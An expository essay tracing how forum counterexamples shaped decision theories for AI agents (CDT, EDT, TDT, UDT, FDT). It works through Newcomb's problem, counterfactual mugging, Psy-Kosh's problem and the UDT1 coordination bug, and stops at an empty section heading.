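# How counterexamples on research forums have shaped decision theory for AI

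## Decision theory for AI and the forums where it is discussed

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent here is anything that makes choices, whether a person, a company or a chess program. Most theories share an outline: give each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), weight that number by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an act *a* is

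EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) · U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability that *o* comes about if the agent does *a*. The trouble lies in that "if". People read it in more than one way, and on a small family of odd problems the readings give opposite advice.

Since about 2009, much of the decision theory meant for artificial agents has appeared on a few web forums. One person posts a claim, and another answers with a toy counterexample, a small invented decision problem on which the claim gives a wrong or absurd answer. The first person then withdraws, repairs or defends the claim. Almost all of these exchanges assume familiarity with two older problems.

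### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the usual version, in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in the past, has already prepared box B and left. She put the million in it if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind.

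Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. On this reading of "if", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, an outcome's probability depends on an act only so far as the act helps to cause it. Nothing the agent does now can fill or empty box B, so let *p* be the probability that it is already full:

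- box B alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, and CDT recommends it ("two-boxing").

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that has the highest expected value on the supposition that it learns it has done it. Learning that one has taken only box B is good news, because the predictor has probably foreseen it:

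- box B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends taking only box B ("one-boxing"). With these sums, it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem point out that they end up rich. The standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality by offering more money to people disposed to leave some of it behind, and that this is no reason to leave it behind.

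The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, favors CDT, whereas the previous problem may seem to favor EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both. People who have the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under CDT, the agent should smoke, because abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Under EDT, the agent should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. If smoking raises the agent's probability of having the lesion by even about a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss outweighs the $1,000.

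The two problems look alike because in each, something outside the agent's control has already settled whether it gets the million before it decides whether to take a sure thousand. In 2010, Yudkowsky offered a test to show that they differ. If a follower of CDT can sign a binding contract before the prediction is made, she will commit to one-boxing, because the contract causes the prediction, but she will refuse to commit to not smoking, because that contract has no effect on the lesion. Much of the later work on the forums is an attempt to find a single rule under which an agent both one-boxes and smokes.

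People who know the lesion problem well still dispute the textbook verdict on it after forty years. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that an agent who knows its own cravings already has the evidence that smoking would supply, so EDT can recommend smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Abram Demski, one of the main writers on the forums, holds that EDT and CDT do the same thing on this problem, a view he gives in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger copied to LessWrong.

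### Agents made of code

A predictor who is right about people 99% of the time is fictional, but any competent engineer with access to a computer program's source code might predict the program that accurately. She can read the code, copy it, or run it on the question at hand and look at the answer.

An agent that follows CDT can do badly simply because it faces a copy of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical deterministic programs that play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that follows CDT treats the other's move as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. It values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 2*p* + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Because the programs always make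 the same move, the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. CDT leads to the worse one because its calculation includes cases where the programs move differently, which can't happen.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. Against an opponent who makes the same move nine times in ten, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2. (With these payoffs, the break-even point is a match three times in four.)

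Someone who can read an agent's code can also exploit it, and EDT is vulnerable to this. In an example from the same paper, an AI trader assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and works out from the trader's code whether it would pay her $100 million if it received a certain letter. She sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the trader would pay, or there is a scandal and the trader would refuse. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. A trader that follows EDT reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas refusing would mean there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. This trader gets the letter 99.6% of the time and loses about $100 million on average,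 while a trader that would refuse almost never gets the letter and loses $0.6 million on average.

A deeper puzzle behind these cases is how an agent can determine what would happen if it chose differently. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best input. The robot has no such function, because its own choice is a fact about the world, and copies of it may be running elsewhere. A deterministic program always gives the same output on a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 always equals 7336. To weigh its options, it must somehow work out what would be true if that fixed computation had a different output. The answer is a logical counterfactual, and there is no generally accepted account of how to find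 one.

Three theories developed around the forums start from the idea that an agent should regard itself as choosing the output of a computation, wherever that computation runs. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, credit Wei Dai and Yudkowsky with independently coming up with the idea.

Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as though it determined the output of the computation it shares with its copies and predictors. The agent still takes its observations into account in the ordinary way. LessWrong users were arguing about TDT by name in 2009, but Yudkowsky did not publish a paper on it until 2010, and at least one commenter asked how anyone was supposed to understand references to unpublished material.

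Dai was impatient with the same delay and saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposed an alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT tells the agent to choose what would have been best given its beliefs before any observation. It differs from TDT in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, provided she predicted that it would hand over the $100 when asked. After seeing tails, a TDT agent reasons from that result and keeps its money. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

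Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in their 2017 paper. It tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. FDT is closely related to UDT, and Bensinger says in a conversation with Demski that it got a new name partly because "UDT" had come to mean several different things. It is less clear how close FDT is to TDT, and the two disagree in that conversation about whether the name "FDT" covers TDT too.

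### From mailing lists to the Alignment Forum

Some of the people involved had been talking by email for a decade before LessWrong existed. Their oldest forum was Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. On 15 January 1998, Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited readers to a new list, "everything", for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. One suggested topic was what probability to give each universe one might be in. The same question comes up in Dai's 2009 post, where the AI has to weigh every program that its universe might turn out to be. Yudkowsky started SL4 as an offshoot of Extropians. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first message to 6 February 2000 and lists superintelligent AI among its subjects.

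In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009, and some of the first users came from SL4. LessWrong was a community blog with Reddit-style software, so readers could write their own posts, reply in threads and vote. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013 and was lowest in 2016–17. A team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017.

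By 2010, some of the discussion took place on a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop, which ran alongside the site. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the philosopher Gary Drescher proposed a decision problem to the list in April 2010, and outsiders could not read it until Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011.

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened to the public on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. It was created by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000 under another name. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome, new contributors!*. Members joined by invitation. Anyone else could submit a link to work posted elsewhere, and the link became public after two members liked it. The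 forum's scope was narrow. Decision theory was near the top of its list of topics, and "non-technical philosophizing" was among the things contributors were meant to post elsewhere.

Its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, came from the LessWrong team. The beta launched in July 2018 and the full site on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) told users that the team would import the older forum's content and redirect its links, which is a large part of why posts from 2015 are still easy to find.

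The new forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment on it directly. Everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply, and members could promote good LessWrong posts or comments to the forum. According to AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021 non-members could submit work to the Alignment Forum itself and were due a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if the work was refused. Some users disliked the two tiers. In one of the first replies to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, a user complained about "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide it.

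Votes on these sites add up to a score, called karma, for each post, comment and user. Since 2018, LessWrong has shown two scores for Alignment Forum material, one from everybody and one from forum members. Karma gives a rough idea of what readers thought of a post, but not why. Readers give their reasons in the comments, where many of the counterexamples also appear publicly below the claims they dispute.

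Authors can change a post after publishing it, and many mark the change with a note. Dai's 2009 post ends with a paragraph, headed "Added:", explaining that the idea later came to be known as updateless decision theory. A note can also record that a commenter has found a mistake, but this depends on the author's goodwill. Posts and comments also stay up only as long as their authors are willing to leave them there. When a user of the beta asked about deleting things, Habryka answered that authors could always move a post back to drafts or edit the content out of a comment.

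MIRI ran a forum and also did its own research on decision theory, published by its researchers Yudkowsky, Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Soares and Fallenstein made the institute's case for the subject by arguing that people who can't formally state what the best decision would be, even in theory, are probably not ready to build a machine that approximates it in practice.

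MIRI also brought people together in person. On the day the Alignment Forum's beta opened, readers asked why so many posts had appeared at once. The participants in MIRI's summer fellows programme had spent the day writing up their ideas. The previous year's equivalent had produced about two posts. There were also smaller local workshops, called MIRIx. In a mailing-list thread about one of them, *MIRIxUW workshop, March 21* (2015), a participant doubts that the agents in certain problem cases really follow EDT, cites a lack of time, and invites the others to read a post by "Benja" and reconstruct the argument themselves. Presumably many objections were never developed further than that. It also matters that many of the readers best able to find a flaw in a MIRI researcher's claim were colleagues or had been guests at MIRI's events.

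At a philosophy journal, by contrast, the author sends a manuscript to the editors, who may reject it at once or pass it to one or more referees, usually specialists whose names the author never learns. Each referee writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. If the editors ask for revisions, the author rewrites and resubmits, and the referees may look again. The editors make the final decision. Readers see only the accepted papers, and the reports normally stay private. A rare exception is *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post in which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Schwarz had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote in 2018 that two decades earlier they might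 have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that an online forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review.

The six cases that follow were selected because each has a surviving public record of a claim, a counterexample to it and a response. This leaves out anything people settled on closed mailing lists, at workshops or in conversation, and it probably favours authors who were willing to leave their mistakes public.

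## A bug in updateless decision theory

The first case began in June 2002 on Dai's "everything" mailing list, seven years before updateless decision theory (UDT) existed. Hal Finney, another member, had asked whether it is better to run a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or to run it once along with a different, slightly less pleasant one. The first option has higher average pleasantness and the second has more variety. Finney initially had no preference.

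Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, replied that the answer is a matter of taste, and that this refutes the well-known self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers you might be. A copy with an even chance of being either of two people would then seem to have to compare averages, which would rule out a preference for variety. Thirteen days later, Dai withdrew the claim in a postscript, writing that the assumption might be fine and that the mistake was probably in how Dai had used it.

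### The television and the stereo

Dai explained the mistake on 15 July in *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002). A person, S, has two copies, A and B. Each copy must choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy it is, and their choices win prizes for S:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | good television | worse television |
| Copy B | stereo | good television |

Of the individual items, S likes the good television best and the stereo least. But S would rather own the good television and the stereo than two good televisions.

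In June, Dai had averaged the value of a copy's own prize. Option 1 then comes to ½U(good TV) + ½U(stereo) and option 2 to ½U(worse TV) + ½U(good TV), so option 2 looks better. But if both copies choose option 2, S ends up with the good television and a worse one instead of the good television and the stereo. Dai first blamed the self-sampling assumption for this result, but by July thought the real fault was that the sum left out the other copy's choice.

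Suppose one copy expects the other to choose option 1. If the first also chooses option 1, S is certain to get the good television and the stereo. If it chooses option 2, S has an even chance of getting the worse television and the stereo or getting two good televisions, and both outcomes are worse than the good television and the stereo. So both copies choosing option 1 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice alone.

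Both copies choosing option 2 may also be an equilibrium. This happens if S values one good and one worse television above the average of the two mixed results (the worse television with the stereo, and two good televisions). Dai wrote that the copies can then agree ahead of time on option 1, or coordinate on it "implicitly". (Dai twice calls option 2 the rational choice where the message's own calculations favour option 1.) The message doesn't explain how copies would coordinate implicitly, and eight years later Dai found that UDT could fail to coordinate this way.

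In June Dai had also suggested that a copy should think of itself as both A and B. That works for the prizes, because both copies want the same thing. To show that it can fail in other cases, Dai described an amnesiac prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get one year in prison if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither remembers which player they are. Someone who thinks of themselves as both players will cooperate, which Dai found counterintuitive. Someone who expects the other player to cooperate does better by defecting, whichever player they turn out to be. This analysis assumes that one player can defect while the other cooperates. UDT later dropped that assumption for players who run the same program on the same information.

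Finney (2002), in *Re: SSA and game theory*, replied the next day by asking why A and B should care what S wins. UDT partly resolves this, because a UDT agent's utility function covers whole histories of the world. The agent can therefore value S's stereo without first settling which person in the story it is.

### Good plans that look bad later

Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) on LessWrong on 19 March 2009. The predictor, which forum users call Omega, asks for $100 after tails and might have paid $10,000 after heads. Nesov ruled out the usual ways around the problem. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it cannot sign a contract in advance that fines it $1,000 for refusing to pay. Omega will never come back. Nesov also asked readers to suppose that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of the quantum multiverse, so that hardly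 any other version of the agent collects the $10,000.

A commenter pointed out that, according to the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, someone named Korff had come up with the same problem by 2007.

Another commenter introduced "No-mega", who pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If an agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise plays Omega's game, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only when *p* is below about 33%. Defenders of paying answered that the problem stipulates Omega, and that nobody has any reason to expect No-mega. That is a fair reply for this problem, but it implies that a UDT agent's behaviour towards Omega depends on what else it once thought might happen. A more damaging version of the objection appeared in 2024.

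Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory (TDT) updates on observations, admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory under which an agent pays Omega. One user then proposed mapping all the states the world could pass through and calling a decision best if it belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility over the whole map. The user later reported spending four hours trying and failing to turn this into a useful formalism, but the proposal was, in outline, the repair that Dai made to UDT the following year.

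Later in 2009 a LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh found a similar conflict with no predictor in it, by adapting a puzzle of Yudkowsky's about copies of one person in coloured rooms. Vladimir Slepnev restated Psy-Kosh's problem in December 2010. Ten people want to raise money for a charity. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. After heads she makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider". After tails she makes nine of them deciders. People learn only their own status. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates as follows:

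| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider answers "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider answers "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, the group can compare two plans:

- always answer "yea": 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550
- always answer "nay": $700

So they should agree on "nay". Now one of them learns that she is a decider. Nine people in ten become deciders after tails and only one in ten after heads, so by Bayes' rule the probability of tails is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. She does the sums again:

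- "yea": 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910
- "nay": $700

"Yea" now looks better. Every decider will reason this way however the coin fell, so the group will average $550. Slepnev gave no points for merely saying that UDT requires "nay" and required people to find the error in the second calculation.

One explanation is that the $910 counts the same money repeatedly, because after tails nine deciders each credit their own answer with the whole $1,000. If each counts only a ninth of the money raised after tails, "yea" comes to 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $111 = $110 and "nay" to 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $78 = $140, the same ratio as $550 to $700. Stuart Armstrong developed an "anthropic decision theory" for related problems, including ones in which the agents are not identical.

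A decider can also use ordinary game theory to justify keeping to the plan. Suppose the ten have agreed on "nay" and she treats the others' answers as fixed. Answering "yea" would then cause a disagreement after tails, so it is worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10, far less than $700. But if she expected the others to say "yea", she should say "yea" too, because it would be worth $910 and "nay" only $70. As with the two copies in 2002, there are two equilibria, and only a prior agreement picks out the better one. Some readers deny that the problem shows any fault in standard theory. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, a reply on LessWrong, argues along similar lines.

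The problem is most serious for an agent that updates on being a decider and also treats its own answer as everyone's answer. TDT does both, so the problem counts more heavily against TDT than against causal decision theory. UDT does not update. It compares $550 with $700 and answers "nay", without needing any agreement beforehand.

A LessWrong post of July 2026 turns counterfactual mugging into Psy-Kosh's problem in small steps. It starts with a mugging in which the agent loses $1 after heads and gains $5 after tails. The predictor learns what the agent would do by simulating it. Next, the post changes the setup so that each of the two situations is only more or less likely to include a choice. In the last version, ten copies of the agent share a bank account. Nine of them get a green marble after heads and one does after tails, and those with a green marble decide whether the account takes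 the bet. Before the coin is tossed, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $5 = $2. A copy that sees its green marble and updates calculates an expected value of 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $5 = −$0.40, so it refuses. This is Psy-Kosh's problem with "yea" and "nay" exchanged.

In 2010, Slepnev already expected someone to connect Psy-Kosh's problem to counterfactual mugging, and objected that Psy-Kosh's story involves no predictors, copying or amnesia. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein analysed both problems using the same definitions and called Psy-Kosh's a "probably counterfactual mugging". In Psy-Kosh's problem, a decider's information only makes the other worlds unlikely, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent's information rules them out.

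### Two copies that must choose differently

The original version of UDT, now called UDT1 or UDT 1.0, is more precise than the slogan about choosing from one's earlier point of view. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.

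Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a note from 2011, sets out the rule in full. The agent has a list of programs that the world might consist of. Write E for a complete account of how all those programs run, and U(E) for how much the agent values it. The agent also has a function M, its "mathematical intuition". M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. The value of an output is then

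EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over every E. The agent returns the Y with the highest total.

The theory is updateless because the agent never throws out the histories that conflict with X. In counterfactual mugging, X is the news that the coin landed tails, but the sum still includes the histories in which it landed heads and the predictor consulted the agent's code. The output "pay" raises the agent's winnings in those histories, so the agent pays.

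Dai's explanations of how UDT1 handled particular problems usually had the agent find the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then follow it. The rule itself has the agent choose an output only for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing this way would always match the best mapping, because the agent takes account of how its instances are connected. On 18 February 2010, Dai posted a counterexample.

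Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 has to work out what would follow from its choosing A. Dai considered both possible answers:

- Perhaps copy 2 would choose A as well. By symmetry, if copy 1 chose B, so would copy 2. Then the copies always match and always get nothing.
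- Perhaps copy 2 would choose B. By symmetry, if copy 1 chose B, copy 2 would choose A. Then both letters seem to earn $10, copy 1 has no reason to prefer either, and it might as well choose A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning about its own input, and it chooses A too. They get nothing.

Dai suspected TDT of having the same bug but did not claim to understand it well enough to be sure.

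The repaired version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. It looks at every policy *f*, meaning every rule that assigns an output to each possible input, and works out

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is now the probability of E if the agent implements the whole of *f*. It picks the policy with the highest total, *f\**, and only then looks at its input and returns *f\**(X). In Dai's game there are four policies:

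| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same search in the same order and break the tie by the same rule, such as taking the first winner on the list. So both choose "A if you are 1, B if you are 2", and copy 1 picks A while copy 2 picks B. The tie no longer causes a problem because the copies now break it between policies, which are the same for both, instead of between letters.

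The bug can matter even when there is no tie. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example in which one plan is plainly best. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory, tells it that this is its second try, and has it press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. A UDT1 agent that expects its other self to press red will press red, because that probably earns $5 and green probably earns nothing. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green twice. If the experimenter didn't tell the agent which try it was on, UDT1 would also press green twice, since both presses would be responses to the same input.

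### The dispute over mathematical intuition

Several readers of Dai's post answered the wrong question. Mitchell Porter explained how a person would win the game. Matching A with 1 and B with 2 comes to mind naturally, he said, so it has probably occurred to the person's copy too. Dai replied that the game was easy, and that the point was whether an algorithm could solve it just by considering how its own outputs are connected. Dai complained that some people describe how they would decide, when the task is to design a procedure that would handle this problem and all the others.

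McAllister asked what would happen if the players ran different programs and Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣. They would then need to agree on which comes first. Someone suggested that spades conventionally precede clubs, and someone else searched Google and found 4,090 pages with the suits in that order and 2,950 with the order reversed. (Almost four years later McAllister reread one of the comments in this thread and could not work out what it had meant.)

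McAllister's more serious reply, in a later discussion, was that UDT1 had no bug, or at least that Dai's game did not reveal one. The rule leaves M open, so one can build a UDT1 agent with any M one likes. Give it an M on which copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then calculates that A leads to success and B to failure, and chooses A. Copy 2 does the reverse. They win, and the agent has followed the UDT1 rule to the letter. (One entry in McAllister's first table was impossible by McAllister's own conditions. A later comment has the right one.)

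Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and then credited the agent with knowing them. If M can be chosen freely, anyone can "prove" that some UDT1 agent does the right thing in any problem, and that another does the worst thing possible.

McAllister answered by proposing three conditions on M that don't refer to winning. First, M should predict with certainty what follows from each output. Second, it should be accurate, so that the agent gets the utility it expects. Third, it should stay accurate under interference, meaning that if someone changed only one copy's output, the result should be what M had predicted for that output. McAllister checked every possible M for Dai's game and found that only two satisfy all three conditions. Under one, the copies choose A and B, and under the other, B and A, so they win either way.

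This answers the charge of cheating in this game, but it does not generalise. The condition about interference makes each copy treat the other's choice as fixed, so it allows any equilibrium, good or bad. In the game with red and green buttons, an agent certain that its other self will press red would press red too, get the $5 it expected, and be right that switching to green would have earned nothing. It would meet all three of McAllister's conditions but miss the $10. McAllister had expected that the conditions would need replacing in other problems.

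Nesov also objected to the demand for certainty. Two versions of M pass the test, and nothing in the game favours one over the other, so an agent should be unsure which is right. In Nesov's view, M stands for a general method of mathematical reasoning, which its designer cannot specify separately for each game. In McAllister's restatement, nobody has made progress until they can explain why a good method would have to be certain in this game. Nesov more or less agreed.

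They could not take it further because nobody knew what M, the mathematical intuition, was. Dai had acknowledged that it was a black box, and had compared it with the prior in evidential decision theory, which that theory also leaves unexplained. But an agent can't estimate what would happen if it returned A without some account of logical counterfactuals, and Dai's supposed counterexample depends on that estimate. Both cases in Dai's argument assume that M treats the copies symmetrically, which seems reasonable but isn't part of the UDT1 rule. Strictly, Dai showed that UDT1 doesn't guarantee coordination, and it remained unclear whether a proper account of M would. McAllister's 2011 note calls UDT1.1 an improvement and doesn't mention the dispute.

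UDT1.1 works when all the agents have the same program and the same preferences. Dai had joined the exchange to ask about a harder case, in which two agents are alike except in what they want. If they make different choices, one gets 4 and the other 5, depending on who chose what. If they make the same choice, both get nothing. No single policy is best for both of them, and Dai could see no principled way for them to settle on either outcome. The February post had already suggested that the general problem of reaching a fair result between different agents might have no solution along these lines. Dai suggested that they might have to start from a rule for merging preferences and then work out how to get agents to accept it.

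### What the repair cost

A UDT1.1 agent has to search through every policy before it acts. In 2024 a user called Diffractor began a ten-part series on a proposed successor, UDT1.01, by working out how long this search would take. Suppose the agent receives one of |O| possible observations at each of *n* steps and can respond with any of |A| actions. It could face roughly |O|ⁿ different situations. A policy names an action for each one, so there are about |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies, and the search time is doubly exponential in *n*. With two observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 situations, and the number of policies has 308 digits. An agent that chose one action at a time would compare two options in each situation.

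The other difficulty concerns learning, and a faster computer would not remove it. In the problems that UDT was meant for, what happens next can depend on the agent's entire policy, including what it would have done in situations that never arise. For any policy, someone can invent an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every deviation. No agent can learn to do well in all of these environments, just as nobody can learn an arbitrary function without seeing most of its values. People who apply UDT to a toy problem avoid the difficulty by putting a full description of the environment into the agent's prior. Diffractor blamed this habit for a decade of slow progress.

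Diffractor proposed considering a narrower class of environments and going back to something like UDT1, an agent that improves its actions one at a time until it reaches a policy that is probably good enough. Such an agent makes no special effort to coordinate with itself across branches. To get an algorithm that someone could run, Diffractor was willing to accept the bug that Dai had fixed.

Some also doubt whether an agent should be this updateless. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would be paying the agent $10,000 every week. The expected-value calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent pays forever. Many people who would pay once start to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and they may feel this way sooner if Omega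 replaces the coin with a digit of pi. This version is a counterlogical mugging, because the world in which the agent would have been rewarded, where pi has a different digit, is mathematically impossible.

A defender of UDT can accept this result, since the agent once thought the deal was good. Demski's next example is harder to accept. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it has a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents, but only those whose policy is to update everywhere, including on Earth. The agent then finds itself on Earth. It knows it isn't in Lizard World, but it doesn't update on this, so it follows the policy the lizards reward and refuses to pay Omega. The lizards resemble No-mega. In 2009 one could dismiss No-mega as a distraction from the problem as stated, but an agent that has to learn about the world needs to start with a broad prior,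 which gives some weight to many such possibilities. So people who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging are assuming that nothing else in its prior interferes.

Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent always follows UDT, but its prior includes some of its earlier observations, and the amount included grows without limit. The agent could still pay Omega the first few times but would eventually stop. Demski does not fully endorse the condition, and an imaginary critic in the essay raises a good objection. The critic says that UDT departs from the best play in the current situation only when it has a good reason, and that this condition makes it ignore good reasons once they are old. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is. The critic adds that an agent that updates will want to modify itself into one that doesn't. Demski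 responds that nobody had proved that UDT agents would want to stay as they are, either.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, argued on LessWrong in 2024 that the difficulty is a trade-off that no cleverer version of UDT will remove. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information gains whenever the information is useful, but also gives other agents a way to manipulate it. Soto's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who watches the opponent and responds sensibly will swerve for anyone who has committed to going straight. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, before learning anything about the opponent, but if both do, they crash. Gathering all the information and then deciding which parts to use doesn't help, because that decision would also depend on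 the information.

Yudkowsky commented that this misdescribed the theory. An updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything, because it responds to each piece of news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that talk of agents being "scared" of information had been a simplification for lay readers. But the past self still has to decide in advance, when it knows least, which news should affect which actions, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. Yudkowsky's correction therefore describes UDT accurately but doesn't refute Soto's argument. Another commenter concluded that problems with several players can't be reduced to problems with one, and Soto largely agreed. Dai had found the same limit in 2010 with the two agents who wanted different things.

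In 2025, Demski and colleagues gave the missing proof that UDT agents would want to stay as they are. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it. Their first theorem is that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it decides. The proof takes only a few lines. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it, and by fairness the two are worth the same.

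The three were not satisfied with this result because a UDT1.1 agent makes all its choices in one calculation, which no real agent could do. Such an agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. They therefore turned to UDT1, which makes each decision as it comes up. A UDT1 agent that knew about its coordination problem would want to turn itself into a UDT1.1 agent, so their second theorem has to assume that no such problem arises. They call that assumption bold and unjustifiable. Their third theorem replaces it with narrower ones. For example, each self-modification may change only one response to one observation, and the agent must know how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move is before you have found it.

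They also describe a mugging that bears on the argument between Yudkowsky and Soto. Omega asks for $10 after heads, and after tails she gives $100 to an agent who would have paid. Her coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and she lets the agent watch some practice tosses first. If after tails she considers only what the agent would have done having seen those same practice tosses, a UDT1.1 agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If she instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and pays, as it would for a fair coin. So UDT1.1 can learn from evidence, and does so exactly when Omega's own reasoning takes the evidence into account.

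Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that a foolish first guess about a digit of pi does no lasting harm. They don't yet know how to do this. An agent that hasn't done much thinking can have almost any opinions about mathematics, and it isn't clear what should count as an observation when the agent learns something just by calculating.

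## The five-and-ten problem

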